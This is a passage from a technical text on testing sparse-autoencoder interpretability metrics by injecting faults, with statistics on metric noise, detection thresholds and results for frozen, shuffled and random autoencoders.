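The first step is a structural check that the fault is in place. For faults in stored weights, *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* compares the weights before and after injection, and requires that only the targeted weights changed, and by the intended amount to within one part in a million. Passing this check doesn't confirm that the fault does any harm, because the network may barely use those weights.

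Synthetic data give the best evidence of harm. Chanin uses two measures there. The mean correlation coefficient pairs each decoder direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_{\pi(j)}$, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and averages over the $m$ pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\cos(w_j, d_{\pi(j)})\right|$$

The other measure is an F1 like the parent F1 in the worked example, computed for every latent against the true feature it tracks best. The two measures can disagree. As L0 rises, the correlation stays high while F1 peaks and then declines on most designs. A cautious tester would call a mutant worse only if one measure falls and the other doesn't rise.

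On a real language model, the tester can replace the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If reconstruction error is the only evidence that a mutant is worse, that mutant can't be used to test explained variance, which is the same quantity on another scale.

Mutation studies of neural networks often have no such independent evidence. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, label a mutant "equivalent" if the largest available test set fails to kill it. Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, assembled 14,227 training runs with and without known faults, and dropped every mutant that the statistical test did not detect. This is reasonable for building a collection of faults with visible effects. But if testers dropped every fault that an interpretability metric missed,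 every metric would get a mutation score of 1. The tester should put changes whose effect nobody can establish into a third group and report how many there were.

Faults that are too easy to detect also inflate the mutation score, so *muPRL* (2024), a mutation tool for agents trained by reinforcement learning, excludes them. The useful range of fault severity differs between networks. For one digit classifier, Jahangirova and Tonella had to delete 25% of the training data before the full test set detected the fault, and 99% before the weakest test set did. For another network, the figures were 5% and 75%.

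### Changes that do no harm

The simplest harmless change to an autoencoder is to reorder its latents. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, the tester makes three replacements together:

$$W_{\text{enc}} \to P^\top W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b_{\text{enc}} \to P^\top b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W_{\text{dec}} \to W_{\text{dec}} P$$

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) states that permuting the latents in the encoder and decoder together leaves the training objective unchanged, provided that the activation function treats all latents alike and TopK handles ties consistently. Permuting $W_{\text{dec}}$ alone gives the swapped decoder, which is a gross fault.

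Some scores will still change a little after reordering. The automated interpretability score uses a random sample of latents, and the same random seed now selects different ones. Order also matters for some uses. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts latents by their average squared activation so that the first few alone give the best possible reconstruction. Shuffling that autoencoder's latents would make reconstruction significantly worse for anyone using only the first few.

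The worked example used rescaling, another harmless change, and L1 wrongly reacted to it. Other sparsity penalties have the same weakness. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) points out that with a linear decoder and unrestricted weights, rescaling alone can bring any smooth sparsity penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Rescaling can also affect metrics that intervene on a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that setting a latent to 1 may not be an equally strong intervention in two dictionaries, and recommends recording decoder lengths.

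Rescaling each latent by a different factor needs more care, because sparse probing ranks latents by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples. Suppose latent A averages 1.0 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones, while latent B averages 0.6 and 0.2 and is a much poorer detector. At $k = 1$ the metric selects A. If the tester multiplies B's activations by 10 and divides its decoder direction by 10, B's gap grows from 0.4 to 4. The metric then selects B and accuracy falls, though the autoencoder's reconstruction hasn't changed. Setting all decoder directions to length 1 before scoring, with activations rescaled to match, prevents this false alarm. In a TopK autoencoder, unequal factors are not harmless, because they change which latents are among the largest and are therefore kept.

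Whether a change is harmless can also depend on what the method is for. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) considers a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder directions of length 1, in the columns of $W$, and rotates the latents by an orthogonal matrix $Q$. With $W' = WQ$,

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

so every reconstruction is the same. A probe that reads all the latents also loses nothing, since it can rotate its own weights to match. A probe that reads one latent can lose a lot. Let two latents each carry an independent property with the value 1 or −1, equally often. Either property is then readable from a single latent with 100% accuracy. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each latent holds the sum or difference of the two properties, and the best accuracy from one latent is 75%. For someone who wants to compress activations, the rotation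 is a harmless change. For someone who wants one latent per concept, it is a fault, and explained variance misses it completely. The tester has to decide which before running the test.

### The noise of a metric on one autoencoder

To measure noise, Chanin ran each SAEBench evaluation five times with different seeds on one autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma models. The autoencoder has about 65,000 latents and takes activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as input. Since the autoencoder never changed, all the variation came from the metric. The table gives four results, where $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs.

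| Metric | Mean | $s$ | $s$ as share of mean | Single-run threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The metric in the last row removes the latents that most affect one probe and measures how much more that probe degrades than probes for related classes.

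The threshold is the smallest difference between two single runs that noise alone would rarely produce. Suppose the intact and the damaged copy are equally good and each score has variance $\sigma^2$. If the runs are independent, the difference $\Delta$ has variance $2\sigma^2$. Nobody knows $\sigma$, so Chanin replaces it with $s$. With five runs behind $s$, the ratio $\Delta/(s\sqrt{2})$ follows a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, which lies beyond ±2.776 only 5% of the time. Hence

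$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\,s$$

If $\sigma$ were known exactly, the multiplier would be 2.77. It is larger here because $\sigma$ is estimated from only five runs, which narrow it to between about $0.6s$ and $2.9s$.

In the last row of the table, the threshold is so large that the score would have to fall by 88% in a single run of the damaged copy to count as detected. When only 10 latents are removed, the same metric has a mean of 0.025 and a threshold of 0.039, so even a fall to zero would be treated as noise.

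The formula also assumes that the damaged copy is as noisy as the intact one. Chanin reports that noise varies by up to about twofold between autoencoders, but the full results contain larger gaps. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, $s$ is 0.021 on the Gemma autoencoder and 0.003 on one for Llama-3.1-8B. Running several seeds on each copy is safer than taking $s$ from a published table.

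With $S$ seeds on each side, the threshold for the difference between the two averages becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

This gives $2.27s$ for three seeds, $1.46s$ for five and $0.94s$ for ten. (Chanin's text rounds the first two to $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which is lower than the formula allows.)

Suppose an autoencoder scores 0.852 on sparse probing, with $s = 0.003$, and a mutant scores 0.845, a drop of 0.007. With one seed per side, the threshold is 0.012, so the metric misses the fault. If the averages over ten seeds per side show the same drop, the threshold is about 0.0028 and the same metric detects the fault. If the true drop is 0.007, the drop measured from a single pair of runs will exceed the threshold only about one time in eight, so the miss mostly reflects a weak test. A tester who reports a miss should therefore also report the smallest drop the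 test could have found.

Predicting the direction in advance lowers the threshold for detection. If only a fall counts as detection, the 5% risk lies entirely on one side and the single-run multiplier drops from 3.93 to about 3.0. Large moves opposite to the predicted direction then need a separate category. Chanin found that metrics can move contrary to expectation even without injected faults, as two SAEBench metrics fell as training went on.

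Using the same seed for both copies can also help, because part of the noise then cancels. In automated interpretability, the score depends heavily on which latents the metric happens to sample. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents every time, $s$ fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on the autoencoder in the table but stayed at 0.003 on a smaller autoencoder for the same layer.

### Faults that require retraining

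Rerunning the metric with different seeds is not enough when the fault is in the training data or settings, because training runs vary too. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two autoencoders trained identically except for the seed share only about 30% of their features. The difference between their scores can therefore be real even when neither has a fault.

Let $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ be the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{metric}}$ that between seeds of the metric. With $R$ autoencoders on each side and $S$ metric seeds for each, the variance of the difference in averages is

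$$\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{metric}}^2}{S}\right)$$

Adding metric seeds reduces only the second term. With $\sigma_{\text{train}} = 0.010$, $\sigma_{\text{metric}} = 0.003$ and one autoencoder on each side of the comparison, going from one seed to 100 lowers the standard deviation of the difference only from 0.0148 to 0.0141. Reducing it much further requires more training runs, which take a lot of compute.

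A fault can also be random, as when the tester silences randomly chosen latents. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues made two mutants of one trained image classifier with the same operator, which inverts the output of randomly chosen neurons, and the mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. A tester should draw such a fault several times and treat the draws together as one mutant.

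Jahangirova and Tonella wrote their detection criterion for this situation. With 20 to 25 training runs on each side, the test set kills the mutant if

$$p < 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad d \geq 0.2, \qquad d = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{original}} - \bar{A}_{\text{mutant}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The $p$-value comes from a generalised linear model that predicts accuracy from whether a run used the original or the mutant. $d$ is Cohen's effect size, the difference in means divided by the typical spread between runs. The test also requires enough runs for a statistical power above 0.95. Later tools used the same form of test with different numbers. For example, Jahan used $d \geq 0.5$ and 15 runs.

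Jahangirova and Tonella compared their criterion with the alternative, a fixed rule such as counting a mutant as killed when accuracy drops by at least 1%. For one network trained on small colour photographs, the test set killed a mutant with missing training data under their criterion. A 1% rule counted the same mutant as killed in 64% of the individual runs, a 5% rule in 16% and a 10% rule in none. Two testers applying the same rule to different runs could easily have reached opposite verdicts.

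With 20 accuracies on each side, requiring $d$ to be at least 0.2 or even 0.5 excludes nothing, because a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations isn't significant anyway. The condition would matter with hundreds of runs, when tiny differences become significant. The power requirement is stricter, because 20 runs a side reach a power of 0.95 only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations.

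*A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) showed that the criterion can give different results for the same weaker fault, depending on which trained models are sampled. Tambon et al. trained 200 intact digit classifiers and 200 for each of five amounts of deleted training data, then repeatedly drew 20 intact and 20 faulty classifiers and applied the criterion with $d \geq 0.5$.

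| Training data deleted | Share of draws that killed the mutant |
|---|---|
| None (intact against intact) | 0.06 |
| 3.12% | 0.13 |
| 9.29% | 0.45 |
| 12.38% | 0.47 |
| 18.57% | 0.85 |
| 30.93% | 1.00 |

The 6% in the first row is about the false alarm rate to expect from a test at the 5% level, though Tambon and colleagues regard it as a flaw. The middle rows are a bigger problem, because the verdict there is close to a coin toss. On the networks that came with an existing tool, the criterion killed the mutant with 9.29% of the data deleted but not the one with 12.38% deleted. Someone grading faults by severity would have concluded that the metric detects the milder fault and misses the stronger one. Tambon and colleagues propose reporting the estimated probability of a kill instead of a yes or no. This conveys the uncertainty, but few people will train 200 autoencoders for each fault to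 estimate that probability.

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* can use just five clean and five faulty runs because it pairs them by seed, which gives five differences (clean minus faulty). If the fault had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore computes the total for all $2^5 = 32$ ways of assigning signs to the five differences, and the p-value is the share of totals at least as large as the observed one. When all five differences are positive, only the observed assignment gives a total that large, so $p = 1/32 \approx 0.031$. With five pairs, this is the only way to get a p-value below 5%. If the differences are 5, 4, 6, 3 and −1 thousandths, for example, making the last one positive gives a larger total, so $p = 2/32 \approx 0.063$ and the fault counts as undetected.

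Under this rule, the study detected 81.7% of 1,955 mutants of encoder models, judged by classification accuracy, but only 55.1% of 2,141 mutants of decoder models, judged by how well they predict text. The study suggests that a later step in the attention computation reduces the effect of some faults. An undetected mutant may therefore be nearly harmless, or the measure may be too coarse to detect it, and the test alone can't show which. The method also takes a lot of compute to scale. All the fine-tuning runs for the benchmark took about 27,000 GPU-hours, on models with at most 125 million parameters.

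### How large a drop is enough

Detection shows only that a drop is larger than the noise. In the sparse probing example, ten seeds a side detected a drop of 0.007. Guessing would score 0.5, so the intact autoencoder is 0.352 above chance and the fault cost it

$$\frac{0.852 - 0.845}{0.852 - 0.5} \approx 0.02$$

or 2% of that distance. Chance is a generous floor, since an autoencoder with random weights still scored about 0.74 in a similar set-up of Chanin's, but even against 0.74 the drop is only about 6%. If the fault had ruined half the latents, a researcher comparing scores would hardly notice. A new training method that gained 0.01 would more than hide it.

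Cohen's $d$ measures the drop in units of noise, so it can't show whether the drop is an adequate penalty for the fault. Here $d$ is $0.007/0.003 \approx 2.3$, and by the usual convention anything above 0.8 is large. But a very steady metric will produce a large $d$ for almost any drop. The tester should report the drop as a share of the distance to a stated floor, with its uncertainty, and say beforehand what share would be adequate for a fault of that severity.

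### Mutation scores and false alarms

Suppose a metric detects 8 of 10 faults. Its mutation score is 0.8, but ten faults are a small sample. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed share, $n$ for the number of faults and $z = 1.96$, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

which here runs from 0.49 to 0.94. The metric might miss half of all such faults or hardly any. With 80 detected out of 100, the interval would be 0.71 to 0.87.

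Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the faults as a random sample of the faults that matter, but testers choose faults they can think of and easily inject. Some will be near copies of each other. If five of the ten are encoder noise at different strengths, all detected, and the other five are each of a different kind, with three detected, the metric has detected four of the six kinds. Averaging by kind gives 0.67 instead of 0.8. The transformer study and DeepCrime, the tool that Riccio and colleagues build on, both average scores over mutation operators.

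Comparing two metrics on the same faults takes more faults than one might expect, because only the faults on which they disagree help show which metric is better. If one metric detects 8 of 10 faults and the other detects 5 of those 8 and no others, they disagree on three. If the metrics were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the first with probability 1/8, so this result is weak evidence that the first is better. With five disagreements, all favouring the first, the probability would be 1/32.

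A mutation score also needs a second number next to it, the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless changes to which the metric reacts}}{\text{all harmless changes}}$$

Here, a change in the metric in either direction counts as an alarm. If a metric has random noise and a 95% threshold, about 5% of harmless changes will cause an alarm by chance. Explained variance on a fixed set of texts has no such noise, so if reordering or rescaling an autoencoder's features changes it by more than rounding error, there is a real defect. The controls should go through the same process as the faults. The controls for damage to a trained autoencoder are reordered and rescaled copies of the original, and the controls for a fault in training are intact autoencoders trained from new seeds.

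The tester must not choose the controls by their scores. The transformer study obtained correct examples for its fault detector by varying things that shouldn't matter, such as the seed or the order of the data, and discarding any variant that its test flagged as different. That is sensible for building training data, but in a test of a metric it would force the false-alarm rate to zero. The false-alarm rate also needs its own confidence interval, since a metric that reacts to none of ten harmless changes could still have a true rate of up to 28%.

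## Testing SAE metrics with damaged autoencoders

Most of the evidence on how SAE metrics respond to damage comes from two studies. Korznikov and colleagues froze part of an autoencoder at random values before training the rest. Chanin damaged finished autoencoders and, for synthetic data, also built a perfect one. Training can partly compensate for a fault present from the start, so freezing part of an autoencoder may damage it less than one would expect.

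### High explained variance without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations with 100 dimensions, in which 20 of the 3,200 known features were active on average. Every autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data's true size and sparsity. Even in the easiest case, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features but the other three designs failed. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs instead of within each one, learned latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, also recovered almost nothing. The three failed designs still had an explained variance of about 0.67.

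In the harder case described earlier, where some features were much more common than others, explained variance was the same for all four designs, even though recovery differed roughly fivefold between TopK and the rest.

It did better on SynthSAEBench, the larger synthetic data set by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. This has 16,384 known features, about two thirds of which are arranged in trees. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on it and measured the average similarity between each true feature and its best-matching latent.

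| Design, with 20 active latents | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Both columns rank the designs in the same order. With 100 active latents, the rankings differed only in the order of two designs whose explained variance differed by 0.002. Explained variance can therefore rank designs correctly, at least on some data, but its absolute value shows little about how many features a design has found.

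The exact recovery rates probably don't carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real features would only be harder to recover than their synthetic ones, because real features are correlated and the synthetic ones are independent. But their synthetic activations are also more crowded, with 20 active features per 100 dimensions, compared with about 7 active latents per 100 dimensions in their Gemma autoencoders with an L0 of 160.

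### Freezing the decoder or the encoder

The study trained three kinds of mutant on real activations. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

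The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Sparse probing, $k=5$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
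| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

RAVEL tests whether editing the latents can change one fact in the model without changing related facts. The target model processes a sentence about Paris, and the autoencoder converts the activation for "Paris" into latents. The test then uses a trained mask to select some of these latents, replaces them with their values for "Tokyo", decodes the result and puts it back into the model. If the aim is to change the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same, and the RAVEL score is the average of the two.

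Two useless edits would each score about 0.5 on this average. Replacing no latents would leave every answer unchanged, for a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. Replacing all of them would ideally change every answer, for a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Korznikov and colleagues describe the frozen decoder's editing performance as surprisingly good, but its score of 0.554 is only a quarter as far above 0.5 as the trained autoencoder's score.

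On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, which leaves the metric almost no room to detect a fault. One collapsed Llama mutant explained none of the variance, and sparse probing on its latents was at chance. It scored 0.485 on RAVEL, the same as an autoencoder with a frozen decoder that explained 29% of the variance.

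The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different mutants: the interpretability and editing scores are from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score matches the fully frozen decoder. No single mutant came close to the trained autoencoders on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on reconstruction and editing, scored 0.126 lower than the trained autoencoder on sparse probing with five latents, a drop of more than a third of the trained autoencoder's lead over guessing. The fully frozen decoder did better on probing but lost a third of the explained variance.

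Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained autoencoders scored significantly higher than the damaged ones, across two designs, three layers and two ways of choosing the random values for the fully frozen parts. Explained variance detected the fault in all 30 comparisons, sparse probing with one latent in 21 and RAVEL in 20. Misses were most common for the soft-frozen decoder, where sparse probing detected the fault in 2 of 6 comparisons and RAVEL in none. For the fully frozen versions, sparse probing detected it in 19 of 24 comparisons and RAVEL in 20. Each side had only three seeds, so some of the misses may reflect a weak test.

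The evidence on automated interpretability is weaker, because the study ran the metric only once, on 200 latents per autoencoder. When Chanin repeatedly scored 200 latents of a Gemma autoencoder, the standard deviation was 0.010, so a single gap of 0.02, such as the one between the soft-frozen and trained versions, is within that noise. The gap is clearer for the frozen encoder. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so its average can't have exceeded $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoder.

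The frozen encoder is also the fairest test for sparse probing and automated interpretability, since both metrics use only the latents' activations. Freezing the decoder affects these metrics only by changing what the encoder learns as it adapts to the decoder's random directions. If the encoder still learns to respond to real concepts, a good score is correct.

### How broken a soft-frozen decoder is

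To show that a soft-frozen decoder can't have learned meaningful directions, Korznikov and colleagues calculate the chance that some true feature lies within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of at least one random starting direction. With $m = 73{,}728$ latents in $n = 2{,}304$ dimensions, the probability is at most

$$m \, e^{-n \tau^2 / 2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316}, \qquad \tau = 0.8$$

The calculation rules out an almost exact match, but a latent can be useful without one. The constraint allows a learned component of length 0.6, so a soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction. That is nearly 30 times the typical similarity between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. It is still a poor copy, and wouldn't count as a match at a cutoff of 0.8.

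The study tightened the constraint to 0.9 and 0.95, so the fault varies in severity. The last row of the table shows the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random initialization.

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
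| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare the three soft-frozen settings and conclude that probing and editing scores barely depend on the constraint. RAVEL looks much more sensitive when the last row, the fully frozen decoder, is included. Its score falls by 0.039 between no constraint and 0.95, then by another 0.119 when the decoder can't move at all. Explained variance also falls more in that last step than in all the earlier steps combined. A learned component of 0.31 evidently improves both scores a lot, so a soft-frozen decoder is far from random, and the fact that it nearly matches the unconstrained version on RAVEL is weak evidence against the metric. Sparse probing shows no such pattern, as its scores for the four constrained versions lie within 0.032 of each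 other, about the same as the variation between seeds.

Ordinary training goes through a similar state. After 5% of its training, an unconstrained JumpReLU autoencoder already had an explained variance of 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. The soft-frozen version of the same design reached 0.79, so it may be better described as an unfinished autoencoder than as a random one.

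The objection doesn't apply to the fully frozen versions, and the metrics mostly detected the fault in those. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three frozen versions and report the gap on each metric separately.

### Shuffled and random autoencoders

Chanin made two damaged copies of a public Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents. One copy had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other had random weights and a threshold that gave it almost the same L0 as the original (124.5 against 124.7). Without this matching, a metric could detect the random copy just because many more or fewer latents fired.

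Two of the metrics in the experiment come from SAEBench and involve removing latents. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), the noisiest metric in the previous section, removes the $N$ latents that matter most to the probe for one class, such as a profession. Its score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the probes of related classes. A high score means a few latents carry information about one class and little about the others.

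Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose that every doctor in its training data is a man and every non-doctor a woman. The probe is supposed to recognise doctors, but can succeed by recognising gender. The metric removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on balanced data:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

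$A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If the biased probe scores 65%, the clean probe scores 90%, and removal raises the biased probe to 75%, SCR is $10/25 = 0.4$.

Chanin ran each metric three times on each copy, with $N = 10$ for TPP and SCR.

| Metric | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
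| Automated interpretability | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| SCR | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability did not detect the shuffled decoder at all, as expected, because neither metric uses the decoder. Both detected the random weights, but on sparse probing the random copy still scored about two thirds as far above chance as the intact autoencoder. Chanin warns that someone who saw only the random copy's score of 0.744 could mistake the copy for a weak but meaningful autoencoder.

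RAVEL detected both faults by a wide margin. Its scores fell well below 0.5, the score for a useless edit, presumably because a scrambled reconstruction also corrupts the attributes that should stay the same.

Chanin also counts TPP as having detected both faults, but the evidence is less clear. The scores drop by 0.042 and 0.044, below the two-sided threshold of nearly 0.05 for three runs per group. A one-sided test for a drop would be borderline. TPP may well respond to these faults, but its starting score is 0.046 with a standard deviation of 0.029, so three runs are too few to show it.

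### Comparing metrics with the true answer

The synthetic part of Chanin's audit checks whether metrics also rank less damaged autoencoders correctly. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so the audit assumes they mainly learned the 4,096 most frequent features. The audit also included four controls. Three were damaged copies of one JumpReLU autoencoder: one with random weights, one with random weights at a matched L0, and one with a shuffled decoder. The fourth was an oracle that used the true feature directions as its decoder and returned the true activations.

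The audit covered sparse probing, TPP and SCR. It left out automated interpretability, which needs real text, and RAVEL, which needs a real language model, because neither can run on synthetic activations. Chanin ranked the 35 trained autoencoders by each metric and compared these rankings with those from the previous section's two ground-truth measures, the mean correlation coefficient for the decoder and F1 for the latents' activations. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With 35 autoencoders, values beyond about ±0.33 would be rare if the two rankings were unrelated.

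| Metric and setting | Correlation with decoder measure | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, $k=16$ | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, $N=100$ | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The sparse probing rows are for single features that the autoencoders should have learned. Sparse probing passes Chanin's lenient rule, which accepts a metric if it tracks either measure. But at $k = 16$ nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, while their decoder measures ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A fault that moved an autoencoder from the top of that range to the bottom would hardly change its sparse probing score.

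At its usual setting of $N = 10$, TPP had almost no correlation with the decoder measure (−0.03) and a strongly negative correlation with F1. Its correlation was +0.42 for features that the autoencoders were not supposed to have learned, where a good metric should show none. When Chanin added the damaged copies and the oracle to the ranking, the correlation with the decoder measure rose to +0.18. That suggests TPP is somewhat better at separating gross damage from normal training than at ranking trained autoencoders.

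For SCR, the value of $N$ determines whether better autoencoders score higher or lower. Even at $N = 10$, SCR's best setting in the table, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the oracle. No autoencoder can be better than the oracle on this data, so each of those 11 has a real fault that raised its score.

Chanin doesn't explain why the oracle does badly, but part of the reason may be that the metric removes a fixed number of latents. In the oracle, only one or two latents represent a spurious feature, so the other eight or nine of the ten removed must represent something else. Removing ten may help more in a worse autoencoder that spreads the same feature over many latents.

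Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data and found that SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. This spread is weaker evidence against SCR than the results for the 35 autoencoders, because each variant had only five trained autoencoders. With five items, two unrelated rankings have a correlation of +0.90 or more about 4% of the time, and a single pair ranked in the wrong order by chance can change the coefficient a lot.

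### Less training as a milder fault

Autoencoders saved partway through training provide faulty versions of varying severity without anyone having to design a fault. Chanin trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 checkpoints of each. Scores for reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL all improved steadily with training.

As training continued, TPP rose in all four autoencoders when $N = 10$ latents were removed, but fell in all four at $N = 50$ and above. Chanin writes in the introduction that TPP gets worse as training continues, which is true only for the larger values of $N$. SCR also fell in all four at $N = 50$ and above. At $N = 10$, it fell in the two BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. These drops are sizeable compared with the intact Gemma autoencoder's SCR score of 0.208.

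Treating the earlier checkpoint as the faulty one assumes that more training makes a better dictionary. This assumption is safe for reconstruction, which training directly improves. It is less safe for the meaning of the latents, because absorption lowers the training loss and could increase as training goes on. A score that falls during training might therefore reflect real harm to the latents. That is less likely here because sparse probing and automated interpretability scores rise steadily, and because 11 imperfect autoencoders score higher than the oracle on SCR.

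Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs, with three seeds each, to test whether the metrics could distinguish them. Only seven of 34 scores depended clearly on the design. Four of those measure reconstruction or the share of live latents, two come from sparse probing with 113 datasets, and the last is RAVEL. For the other 27, differences between seeds and checkpoints mostly hid any effect of the design. Nobody knows which design is best, so there may have been no difference in quality for those 27 scores to detect. But a fault with an effect as small as these design changes would probably not show up in a single run.

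### Checking latents against labelled images

Image data sets with detailed human labels offer a partial substitute for ground truth. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and photographs of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of image models and compared them with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations.

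The study proposes two metrics of its own. For each concept, MATCHScore looks for up to three latents, at least one of which should fire whenever the concept is present and none of which should fire otherwise. It uses F1 to score how closely the latents match the concept, much like the parent F1 in the worked example, and averages the scores over the concepts. TAPAScore tests the same latents on pairs of images that the team made with an image-editing model to differ in one attribute. When the edit gives a bird a spotted breast, the latents for "spotted breast" should switch on and those for its old pattern should switch off.

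Both metrics fell clearly for the untrained autoencoder and for random activations, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing metrics did worse:

- A monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained or random ones.
- Another monosemanticity score, which trains a predictor to relate latents to concepts, failed in the same way on the birds but not on the everyday scenes.
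- CKNNA, which measures whether images that were close together in the original activations remain close in the latents, fell for random activations but rose well above the trained level for the untrained autoencoder.

The CKNNA result clearly shows a fault improving a score. This is probably because random projections tend to preserve distances, so an untrained encoder can keep neighbouring images together without having learned any concepts. Training for sparsity may separate those images.

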